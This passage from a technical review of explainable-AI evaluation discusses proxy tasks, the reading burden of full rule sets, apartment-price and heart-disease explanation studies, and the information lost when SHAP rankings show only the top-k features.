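The analysts lost 8.9% with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the largest loss, so the choice of measure could decide which method looks best. Explanations made of random features led to a loss of 9.0%, about the same as the score alone. Taken together, the real explanations significantly slowed the analysts down. They also made the analysts more confident, who said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with explanations.

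The second study changed several parts of the design at once, so we can't tell which change altered the result. Both studies also presented the stages in a fixed order, so the effect of each kind of information can't be separated from the effect of practice. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another carefully checked them against the data. With only three analysts, habits like these can shape the averages, but the partner organisation had no other fraud analysts. The study setting also lacked the regular feedback on mistakes that analysts get in their normal work, which might have taught them to use the explanations better.

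Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that performance on proxy tasks does not predict performance on real ones. They rely on Buçinca and colleagues for this claim, and their own experiment included no proxy task. The direct evidence against proxies is therefore more limited than one might assume from the number of papers repeating the warning.

### When a proxy is worth using

One advantage of proxy tasks is that researchers can control how correct the explanations are. Baer and colleagues invented both the charts and the AI, so they knew which part of each chart determined the classification and could make the explanations 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Nobody could do that with a bank's neural network, because the true reasons for its decisions are unknown. People predicted the AI less accurately with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. So a proxy task can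 reveal that an explanation is seriously wrong, at least when participants have no other information to rely on. The study did not detect a difference between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

Proxy tasks are also cheaper. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on a study of 173 people, while a bank would struggle to find that many risk managers at any price. But most of the saving comes from replacing experts, and much less from asking an artificial question. Buçinca and colleagues paid each worker $2 for the seven-minute proxy task and $5 for the ten-minute actual task. When the eventual users are ordinary people and the right answers are already known, researchers may as well test the real decision.

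The usual compromise is to screen explanations with a proxy task and use only those that pass in the real task. This works only if an explanation that fails the proxy would also fail the real task. That condition did not hold in Arora and colleagues' results, where a screen based on guessing verdicts would have rejected the word lists, by far the most useful explanation for editing. Screening is safer when the proxy tests an ability the real task requires. A risk manager who can't follow a rule has little chance of noticing that it is dangerous, so testing whether people can follow the rules is a reasonable first filter for the bank. The manager may not need to be able to predict the model's decision on every applicant.

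To validate a proxy, a researcher would have to test several versions of an explanation on both tasks, with different people doing each, and check whether the versions rank in the same order. Two versions are too few, because a worthless proxy would match the real task's order half the time by chance. That chance falls to one in six with three versions and one in 120 with five. The versions should include some deliberately bad explanations, such as rules from an unrelated model, to check that these rank low on both tasks.

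A study has to test whether the explanations that score higher on the proxy task also score higher on the real one. If the same people did both tasks, each person's two scores would probably correlate even if the proxy's ranking of the explanations were random, because careful people would do well on both tasks and careless people badly.

Small expert samples create a further problem, because noise in either set of scores hides agreement. The correlation a researcher can expect to see is roughly:

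observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rₚ × Rₜ)

Rₚ and Rₜ are the reliabilities of the proxy and real-task scores. Reliability is the share of the variation between versions that reflects real differences. If proxy scores from a large group of crowdworkers have a reliability of 0.9 and real-task scores from a handful of risk managers have a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect proxy would show a correlation of only 0.6.

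The real task must also be one where an explanation can help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes working out how much an explanation could, in theory, improve a given decision. In the fraud studies, the possible improvement may have been close to zero, because the analysts could already see the payment data and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signals the analysts used. If so, no proxy could have been validated there, because the explanations would not have differed in how much they helped.

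The bank could test this by planting known faults in the rules of several old loan models and laying out each rule set in five ways. Every risk manager would judge all five layouts, each with a different model, and the bank would count the faults they found. Crowdworkers would do the proxy task with the same material. If both groups' results ranked the layouts in the same order, the bank could use crowdworkers to choose between future layouts of loan rules for its risk managers. It would have to repeat the check before using the same proxy to choose an explanation for applicants.

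## What does it cost people to read a full explanation?

A risk manager who judges five layouts of loan rules has to read five complete rule sets. The most obvious burden is the time this takes. The manager may also misread a rule or lose track of how the rules combine, and so make errors. Reading also takes mental effort, which people may report even when all their answers are right. Attention given to one part of an explanation is not available for the other parts or for the loan application itself.

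### Time, effort and understanding

Reading time, perceived difficulty and accuracy can change separately. In the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues, longer rule sets took more time and felt harder, but accuracy showed no clear change. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) separated effort from understanding more directly. Participants read local explanations, which gave the reasons for individual examples, for two examples of a flower, mushroom or cactus. They then classified six new ones without help. One group read the explanations in full. Another read versions without the details that could not affect the answer, such as spiky leaves when every flower in the set had them. A third read versions that merged details with the same effect, so that two kinds of habitat became "water or mud", and a fourth read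 versions with both changes. Removing details made people answer faster, while merging details made them more accurate. Recording only time or only accuracy would have missed one of these benefits.

Reading time is also hard to interpret. When Truss and colleagues added written commentary to charts, the median time on a page rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds in their main sample. In a second sample of 63 people, it rose by 80% to 158%, depending on the chart. These times included any time people spent entering their ratings or looking at something else, so Truss and colleagues had decided in advance not to treat page time as a measure of mental effort. A short time may mean that people found the text easy or that they didn't read it. A participant quoted in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) said that "users often skip long texts and only read the first sentence".

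Measuring each burden on the reader separately is therefore safer. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) did this for local explanations of recommendations. Participants answered comprehension questions after the explanation disappeared and rated their mental effort separately, and the study used display time only as background information. Few studies of global explanations have been as careful, but *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* cites two in which global explanations increased workload without improving performance.

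### Two features or eight

The largest experiments on the size of a global explanation concern apartment prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four of them with 3,800 crowdworkers, and the version published in 2021 gives fuller results. The model was a linear regression, so its formula was a complete global explanation. The smaller version had two features:

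price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet, this gives 350,000 + 788,000 − 260,000 = $878,000. The larger version kept these three numbers and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

In the first experiment, about 250 people saw each version with its formula, about 250 saw each version with the formula hidden, and another 252 had no model. Everyone received $2.50. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would estimate, saw its actual estimate, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve. The average selling price was $1.2 million.

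| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's estimate | Distance between their estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, formula shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
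| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula predicted it worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. A second experiment with 750 people and prices divided by ten gave the same pattern, with errors of $12,000 for the two-feature formula and $26,000 for the eight-feature one.

The long formula contained everything in the short one. The researchers had chosen the ten apartments so that both formulas gave the same estimate when rounded to the nearest $100,000, as participants saw it. Before rounding, the six extra features changed the estimates by only about $32,000 on average. Someone with the long formula could have ignored the six extra lines and done as well as someone with the short one. Apparently, people either couldn't tell which lines were safe to ignore or tried to use them all and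 got the arithmetic wrong. One of the extra lines may also have confused them, because the model subtracted money for each additional room to correct for overlap with other features.

The damage to people's own price estimates was much smaller. People with the long formula were less accurate than the other three groups that had a model (p = 0.007), but the largest gap was $16,000, or about 1% of the average price, and the researchers looked for this difference only after seeing the results. Readers can apparently misunderstand a model quite badly and still get most of the benefit of its estimates. All four groups would have done better by copying the model, which was off by about $180,000 on these apartments.

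### The apartment with three bathrooms

The researchers used the last two apartments in the test to see whether people would notice when the model was wrong and should not be copied. The clearer case was a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million because its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom. The apartment had no actual selling price, but the estimate was plainly too high.

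People who saw the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated estimate than people who didn't (p = 0.003), even though the formula shows the reason for the mistake. The same happened in the second experiment. The difference disappeared in the third, which had 999 participants. They had estimated every apartment's price themselves before they saw the model, which may have made them look carefully at each one.

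Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, using only the two-feature model because the number of features had not seemed to matter much for catching mistakes. For the odd apartments, half of the participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. The table gives people's average price estimates for two such apartments.

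| Apartment | Model's estimate | Formula shown | Formula hidden | Formula shown, with warning | Formula hidden, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms, 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| Three bathrooms, 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, showing the formula again kept people closer to the mistake. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it halved and was no longer significant.

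Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this information overload, but the formula in the fourth experiment contained just three numbers. If three numbers can overload someone, four hundred rules certainly will. Another possibility is that a visible formula makes an estimate look justified. In the first experiment, though not in the second, people with the short formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature version. Nobody recorded where participants were looking, and the warning doesn't show which account is right, because it told people what to reconsider as well as where to look and would probably have helped under either.

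Local explanations can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants tended to be more confident in wrong outputs when they were given more explanation. The bank should therefore not assume that a risk manager who has just studied the rules is best placed to spot an odd application. Reading rules and checking cases may need to be separate tasks.

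### Liking the longer version

The apartment studies did not measure which version people preferred. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) collected ratings as well as errors in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*. They recruited 50 lay people online, paid them £6 each for a session that took 26 minutes on average, and excluded one who had rushed. Participants read explanations of decision trees that predicted whether a patient was at high risk of coronary heart disease.

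A local explanation gave the one rule that applied to the patient. In the paper's example, Mr Bender is at high risk because he has an unhealthy weight and drinks more than a stated amount, "even if" he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. The global explanation listed every rule in the tree that led to high risk, four in this example, and added that Mr Bender met the fourth. Each kind came in an easy version, from a tree with six end points, and a hard version, from a tree with nine or ten. The hard versions also contained rules that contradicted common assumptions about health.

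Before and after reading, participants ticked the patient features they thought mattered to the model. The error is the share of features they wrongly ticked or wrongly left blank after reading, so ticking at random would give about 50%. The ratings run from 0 to 1.

| | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
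| Helps me completely understand the prediction | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Longer than necessary | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Features marked wrongly | 7% | 13% | 19% | 30% |

The hard global explanation had the highest rating for understanding but also by far the most errors. People noticed that the global explanations were long but did not rate them lower for it.

Sivaprasad and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 49 participants into three groups by their ratings and scores. Eleven people strongly preferred local explanations and understood them well. Sixteen strongly preferred global explanations but criticised the wording. The remaining 22 also rated global explanations highest, but made more errors on them than the sixteen did. The claim that most people preferred global explanations is based on these last two groups. It is weaker than it sounds, because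 the 22 had the mildest preferences and the ratings of local and global explanations did not differ significantly across all participants.

Some of the 30% reflects the wording and the marking scheme rather than the burden of reading several rules. For a global explanation, the correct answer was every feature in the tree, including any that appeared only in low-risk rules, which the text left out. For a local one, it was every feature on the patient's path, even those mentioned after "even if". A reader might sensibly conclude that not smoking had nothing to do with Mr Bender's high risk and leave smoking blank, which counted as a mistake. About half or more of the participants left out such features in the hard versions. Others confused the different cholesterol measurements.

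The ratings are also limited because nobody tested whether participants could tell how the model would treat another patient, as they said they could.

### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

Longer explanations have mostly done harm so far, but an older and much smaller study suggests the opposite. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes soundness, the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the model, from completeness, the extent to which the explanation covers the whole model. If the bank prints 40 of its 400 rules word for word, the explanation is sound but incomplete. If it prints a small surrogate tree that predicts the bank's decision for every applicant but is often wrong, the explanation is complete but unsound.

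The study used a working music recommender that picked artists by finding people with similar tastes among 200,000 users of a music site, and picked songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with paper sheets explaining the system. Some sheets were local and explained why the system picked a song or an artist. Others were global, such as a flow chart of the whole process and a list of every song feature the system could use. Everyone had the list of features, and the other sheets varied by group.

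| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the actual trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, the flow chart |
| Medium | Medium | One tree imitating all 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty |
| High | Low | A sample of the actual trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Low | High | A tree with a single question | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, the flow chart |

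After each song, a researcher asked participants why the system had recommended it. Participants also answered written questions at the end. Kulesza and colleagues counted each person's correct and incorrect statements about the system and converted the difference into a score from 0 to 10 for that person's mental model (their picture of how the system worked).

People with the fullest sheets took three of the top four places, and the highest score was 8.4. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium version to do best, but the medium version and the sound but incomplete one produced the worst mental models.

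Completeness also seemed to make the effort feel worthwhile. Participants rated how demanding and frustrating the task was and whether learning about the system had been worth the time. The balance of benefit over demand and frustration was more than three times as favourable with the unsound but complete sheets as with the medium or the sound but incomplete ones. But people with the unsound sheets also gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness and nothing else. Kulesza and colleagues also found that oversimplified explanations, those with very low soundness, were more mentally demanding.

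In the same study, people who saw the actual trees consulted the song sheet for 7.6 songs on average, compared with 6.3 for people who saw the one-question tree, and they returned to earlier song sheets more often. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that one complicated sheet can take attention away from the others. They also report that people with the actual trees looked at the flow chart 0.8 times each, compared with 1.4 times in the low-soundness group. But only half of the people with the actual trees received the flow chart. If the average includes those who didn't, those who did looked at it about 1.6 times each, and there is no sign that they neglected it.

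These findings come from a qualitative study with four people in most groups and five in the medium one. Even if the sheets had made no difference, there was about a 12% chance that some group would take at least three of the top four places. One researcher coded most of the transcripts alone. The results give good reason to doubt that shorter explanations are always better, but they can't show how much completeness helps.

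### Why the results differ

These studies are better seen as tests of different additions than as a disagreement about whether people can cope with long explanations. The six extra features in the apartment formula gave people almost no information about the estimates they had to predict, yet anyone who applied the formula as written had to work through them. The flow chart in the music study showed how the system found artists, which people could hardly have guessed from the trees. The extra rules in the heart-disease study were in between, since they described the model but applied to patients other than the one shown.

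The studies also measured different outcomes, one favouring fuller explanations and the other shorter ones. In the music study, people could earn points for describing the whole system, and those with incomplete sheets had less information to draw on. In the heart-disease study, a longer explanation usually meant a longer list of features to tick, with more chances to get one wrong. If Sivaprasad and colleagues had asked what would lower a different patient's risk, readers of the single local rule might have done worst. If Kulesza and colleagues had asked people to calculate the system's certainty about a song by hand, 100 trees would have made the task very difficult.

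The fullest version in the music study was "complete" in that it explained every stage of the process, but its song sheets showed only a handful of the 100 trees, and participants could leave any sheet unread. The conditions for reading were also more favorable than in the apartment study. Participants heard songs chosen for them, with a researcher in the room, in a session of up to two hours. The crowdworkers in the apartment study received a flat fee and were asked about a stranger's apartment.

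For the bank, the number of rules is therefore a poor guide to how much effort they take to read. A rule that changes no decisions takes up attention without any benefit, while a page on how the rules combine may make the other pages easier to read. However, none of these studies used anywhere near four hundred rules, and at that length even useful information may be too much.

### Session length, fatigue and pay

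If the bank still wants to show all 400 rules and a risk manager spends 30 seconds on each, one rule set takes three hours and 20 minutes, and five layouts take almost 17 hours. Participants in the heart-disease study earned about £13.85 an hour. At that rate, one rule set would cost £46 per person, or about £2,300 for 49 people. The actual cost would be higher because risk managers charge much more than students on a recruitment website.

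A flat fee would reward skimming, since someone who finished in an hour would earn £46 for that hour instead of £13.85. It would be better to pay for the time the task should take and add a bonus for finding planted faults, so that skimming no longer pays. Recording the time spent on each page can identify people who spent too little time to have read it, but it can't show that the others did read it.

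Readers are more tired by the four-hundredth rule than they were at the first. If everyone sees the rules in the same order and misses a fault near the end, no one can tell from the results whether the fault was subtle or the readers were tired. In the apartment experiments, every group saw the odd apartments near the end, but if reading a formula is more tiring than reading a bare estimate, the people with formulas would have been more tired by then. The bank could split the reading over several days and plant the same fault early for some managers and late for others. It would need about 80 people for each position, with one fault per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share who find the fault. It doesn't have 160 risk managers, so it would have to plant several faults per manager and accept a less precise result.

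Some rule sets also divide into sessions more naturally than others. Breaking between features would keep rules about the same feature together, but a conflict between a rule read on Monday and one read on Thursday will be harder to notice. Managers should be able to look back at earlier rules, as the participants in the music study did.

The third apartment experiment suggests another safeguard. Before opening the rules, managers could write down which risks they expect a good model to consider and how they would decide a few difficult applications. This takes extra time, but gives them their own judgments to compare with the rules. The bank would then have to include the same step when it reviews real models, or the study would overstate how useful the explanation is.

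Some people will drop out of a study this long, and the layout that drives away the most readers may get the best average score because only the most patient remain. The bank should count those who leave as well as those who finish. It could reduce dropout by giving each manager only 40 of the 400 rules, but then no one would judge the whole explanation.

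## What is lost when only the top-k features are shown?

The bank could also shorten the reading by giving every risk manager the same extract, a top-k display. Feature rankings are normally shown this way, and the software often sets the number of features. SHAP, a widely used program for calculating attributions, draws at most ten bars by default, according to its *bar plot* documentation.

### From attributions to a ranking

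To explain one output, SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected output. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. These attributions are local. To turn them into a global ranking, the program ignores their signs and averages their sizes over all cases:

Iⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

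Here φᵢⱼ is the attribution of feature j in case i, and m is the number of cases. Iⱼ is the feature's mean absolute attribution. The program sorts the features by this number and cuts the list at k. The display then covers this share of the total:

Cₖ = (sum of Iⱼ over the k features shown) / (sum of Iⱼ over all features)

Suppose the bank's model adds up contributions from four features, each measured from a baseline of zero.

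| Feature | Contribution | Applicants affected | Mean absolute attribution | Largest attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.3 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Payment history | 0.2 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Past bankruptcy | 4.0 | 1% | 0.04 | 4.0 |

The top three features cover 1.00/1.04, or 96%, of the total, but for every applicant with a past bankruptcy, the hidden feature contributes four times as much as those three together. If the contributions are log-odds, a common scale for such models, a bankruptcy multiplies the odds of default by about 55. Even so, bankruptcy would displace payment history from the display only if it affected more than 5% of applicants.

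Sorting by the largest attribution puts bankruptcy first. The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, a chart with one dot per case, includes code for this sort and notes that the default order favours broad average effects over rare large ones. With this sort, however, a single mistyped entry can put an irrelevant feature at the top.

The zero baseline keeps the arithmetic simple, but SHAP measures from the average, so a feature that contributed the same amount to every score would get an attribution of zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution has a meaning only relative to choices like this one. But the bankruptcy problem occurs with either baseline. Suppose income raises the score by 0.5 for half of the applicants and lowers it by 0.5 for the rest, and debt and payment history do the same with 0.3 and 0.2. Measured from the average,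 bankruptcy contributes 3.96 for 1% of applicants and −0.04 for everyone else, so its mean absolute attribution is 0.08. It still ranks last, and the top three features still account for 93% of the total.

Some programs summarise the features they leave out. shapiq, another Python package, adds a final bar for their sum. In the zero-baseline example, that bar would have a length of 0.04, but it wouldn't show that the whole amount comes from one applicant in a hundred.

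Real models have rare, large effects too. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used 79 features of 14,407 Americans to train a model to predict the risk of death. When they plotted every person's attributions instead of the averages, the distributions for many medical tests had long tails towards higher risk. These tests barely changed the predicted risk for most people, but an extreme result could greatly increase it for the person who had it.

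### Direction, subgroups and interactions

A ranking also leaves out information about the features it includes. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so a bar for income has the same length whether income raises or lowers the risk. In the pneumonia project, a bar labelled "asthma" would have seemed reasonable to any doctor, because doctors expect asthma to matter, but it would have hidden the alarming fact that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

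Adding a plus or minus to each bar doesn't always solve this, because some features have no overall direction. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a feature can rank first and still have a slope of zero in the best straight-line summary of the model. This happens, for example, when very low and very high values both raise the output.

Average feature importance can also fail to describe any individual case. Ibrahim and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which only feature A was informative for half of the cases and only feature B for the other half. Their grouping method sorted 2,000 test cases into one group of 953, where A had 93% of the importance, and one of 1,047, where B had 95%. Across all 2,000 cases, A has 47% of the importance and B has 53%. A top-1 display would show only B, which is the wrong feature for almost half of the cases.

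*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) reports a similar case in real data on school pupils. Absences had almost no importance across the whole dataset but a strong negative association with performance in a subgroup defined mainly by the parents' relationship and a rural home. The study averages signed values, so positive and negative effects may have cancelled out, and a ranking by mean absolute attribution might have placed absences higher.

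Interactions are harder to recover, because the effect of one feature depends on another. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses this small model as an example:

output = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

Suppose a model outputs x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. SHAP divides the interaction equally between the features, so the attribution of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂. When x₂ is 1, this attribution is 2 or −2, and changing x₁ from −1 to 1 raises the output from −2 to 4. When x₂ is −1, the attribution is zero, although the same change still lowers the output from 0 to −2. A ranking shows only two bars of equal length, so its readers can't see that the effect of x₁ depends on x₂.

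Lundberg and colleagues found interactions of this kind in the mortality model. A blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. If age were not among the top k features, a reader could not learn this from the bar for blood pressure.

Even a score of zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero in every case that can occur. The usual version of SHAP combines feature values from different cases, so it also runs the model on combinations that never occur, and the model's outputs there can cancel the feature's real effect. They prove that shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values removes the problem. Their counterexample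 is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens by accident, but someone could also hide a feature this way deliberately.

### When several features share the credit

Suppose the bank records late payments in four nearly identical ways, and the model gives each a contribution of 0.15. Together they contribute 0.6, more than income, but none reaches the top three, where the lowest score is 0.2, for payment history. The display therefore omits the most important information in the model.

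Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, therefore score related features as a group. They work with models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, and they add the contributions within each case before taking the absolute value:

I_G = (1/m) Σᵢ |φᵢ₁ + φᵢ₂ + … + φᵢₙ|

The order of these steps matters because if two features usually push the prediction in opposite directions, adding their separate scores would exaggerate the group's importance. But someone has to decide which features belong together, and different groupings produce different top-k displays.

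Another approach is to drop features that largely duplicate others. For a credit-scoring model, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) starts with the 25 features with the highest SHAP scores. It then removes the lower-ranked feature of each highly correlated pair until 20 remain, but keeps every feature in the top ten. Doing the same in a display would free space for other features, but readers would need to know which omitted features each remaining one represents.

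Correlated features can also swap ranks when the bank retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio. SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings on the same data, and the ratio first in the rest. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

They also prove that no ranking method can avoid such reversals entirely. If two equally good models rely on the two features in opposite orders, a ranking that is the same for both must be wrong about one model unless it declares a tie. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, with interchangeable features tied, but the average describes a collection of models and the bank uses only one. Because rankings can reverse, a persuasiveness score for this month's top three features may not apply to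 next month's, even if the two models make almost identical decisions.

### Seven developers and four rankings

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied how people respond when they see more than one global ranking. They first interviewed ten people who build machine-learning models in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. All ten used rankings by mean absolute attribution, for example to check that a model relied on sensible features or to explain it to colleagues. They knew the method had weaknesses. One called ranking "somewhat arbitrary", and some said the average neglects rare features with large effects.

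Seven of the ten returned for the main study, where they saw rankings by four statistics:

- the mean absolute attribution
- the range, from the lowest attribution to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, which ignores outliers
- the frequency in the top three, the share of cases in which the feature is among the three largest

The table applies these statistics to the version of the loan example measured from the average.

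| Feature | Mean absolute | Range | Typical range | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Debt | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% |
| Payment history | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 99% |
| Past bankruptcy | 0.08 | 4.0 | 0 | 1% |

Bankruptcy ranks first only when features are ranked by range. The typical range excludes it as an outlier, so a second or third ranking helps only if it measures something that the first does not.

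The developers examined either a model that predicts the risk of death or one that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. In the income model, investment losses ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution, but a few extreme cases put them second by range. Investment gains ranked third by the mean but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Working hours were in the top three for 34%, although their mean was much lower (0.43 against 0.73).

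Each developer first saw only the usual ranking and said what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a layperson, and what they would check next. They then saw all four rankings and reconsidered their answers. They mostly talked about three to five features when they had only the usual ranking. After seeing all four, five of the seven developers looked for disagreements between the rankings and used them as clues. One followed up a feature in the frequency ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible and probably came from missing or mistyped data.

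The developers also became less certain that they understood the model. One felt "a little confused" about which ranking to trust, and another said the rankings had widened the confidence intervals on each feature's importance. Charts of every case had been available from the start, so the additional rankings mainly made existing information easier to notice. Their most common complaint was that comparing four rankings might take too long in ordinary work.

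These were one-hour interviews with seven experienced users. All seven saw the single ranking first, so some of their second thoughts may have come from answering the same questions twice.

### Is less certainty a worse result?

If a study measured persuasiveness by asking people how well they understand the model, showing the four rankings would probably have scored worse than showing one. Okeson and colleagues consider the drop in certainty a success because they aimed to reduce overconfidence. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists tend to be overconfident with such charts.

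But doubt is an improvement only if people doubt the beliefs that deserve it. Okeson and colleagues did not score anyone's answers, so we can't tell from their results whether people did. The developer who checked the blood-pressure data had a useful doubt about the model and learned more than someone who merely no longer knows which chart to trust.

A study could test whether people have learned about the model or just become more cautious by asking how probable they think various statements about it are, some true and some false. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Suppose a risk manager has seen the top three features and is 95% sure that income matters most on average, which is true, and 95% sure that nothing outside the top three ever decides a case, which is false. The average score is 0.45. If seeing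 more rankings lowers the manager's certainty about both statements to 60%, the manager has mostly become more cautious, and the score improves to 0.26, still slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. If only certainty about the false statement falls to 60%, the manager has learned something about the model, and the score improves to 0.18.

### Choosing k, and choosing what to show

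Researchers usually choose k for convenience. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, uses a constant number of features per explanation. It suggests that this number could be as large as the user can handle, but leaves other values to future work.

Another option is to choose the smallest k that covers a target share of total attribution, such as 95%. In the zero-baseline loan example, this gives k = 3 and hides bankruptcy. Raising the target to 99% or 99.9% does not guarantee that such a feature is shown, because the remaining attribution could all come from a few applicants.

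Kim and colleagues instead fit a linear surrogate to the model's outputs using only the k selected features, and report its fidelity as the share of the variation in those outputs that it reproduces. This calculation squares the errors, so a few large ones count heavily. If the four features in the second loan example vary independently, the top three account for 0.38 of a total variance of 0.54, or 71%, compared with 93% of mean absolute attribution. From that gap, the researcher could tell that the display omits something large. This check could also miss a feature that is rarer still.

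Submodular pick, the global part of LIME, changes the selection rule instead of the length. It shows a few complete cases with their local explanations, chosen so that together they include as many important features as possible. Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of case i. The importance of a feature is then:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set of cases is the sum of Iⱼ over every feature that appears in at least one of their explanations. Each feature counts only once, so a second case with the same features adds nothing. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage most. This method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

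Suppose there are 100 applicants from the zero-baseline example, one with a past bankruptcy, and each explanation shows three features. The algorithm first picks an ordinary applicant, whose explanation contains income, debt and payment history. Another ordinary applicant would add no new features, so it picks the applicant with the bankruptcy second. These two cases reveal the feature that the top-three ranking hid, but a reader who sees only them can't tell that bankruptcies are rare. Ibrahim and colleagues criticise the method for not reporting how many cases each explanation represents.

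*Why Should I Trust You?* tests submodular pick, a method for selecting which texts to explain, on crowdworkers who had to choose the better of two programs for telling Christian from atheist texts. One program was right on 94.0% of the original test data but only 57.3% of new websites, because it relied on irrelevant words such as names in email headers. The other was right on 88.6% and 69.0%. Shown six explanations of six words each, people chose the better program more often when submodular pick had selected the texts than when the texts were chosen at random. In a second test, people removed words they thought the program should ignore. They removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection, and submodular pick led to a more accurate program.

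The explanations in these comparisons were the same length, so the selection rule alone changed the results. Neither test included people who saw all the explanations, so the tests don't show how much either selection lost.

### Scoring a display is not scoring the explanation

A study that shows people only the top k features measures how persuasive that display is. The full explanation could be more persuasive, because it contains what the display leaves out, or less persuasive, because it takes longer to read. Similarly, the lists of 20 words helped people to change a classifier's verdicts, but nobody tested whether the surrogate's full set of weights would help.

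A test can miss this loss if its cases don't involve the omitted features. Suppose people see the top three features from the loan example and predict the model's decisions for 20 applicants drawn at random. There is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of the 20 has a past bankruptcy, so people could predict every decision correctly even though the display leaves bankruptcy out. Tests of neuron labels that use only the images with the highest activations have a similar problem.

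The researcher can avoid this by including applicants whose scores depend mostly on hidden features and reporting their results separately. Any overall figure should then weight these applicants at their true 1%. If people do badly on them, the cause is the omission of features, so a better layout of the same three bars won't help.

Studies should also publish enough detail for readers to see what participants were judging. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for local attributions. Top-k displays need a similar one, with at least k, the total number of features, the selection rule and the share of attribution covered. Without the share, comparisons between models can mislead, because ten features might cover 95% of the attribution in one model and only 10% in another that uses a hundred features equally. Studies should report the share in the worst-covered cases as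 well as the average. In the zero-baseline loan example, the top three features cover 96% of the attribution on average but only 20% for a bankrupt applicant.

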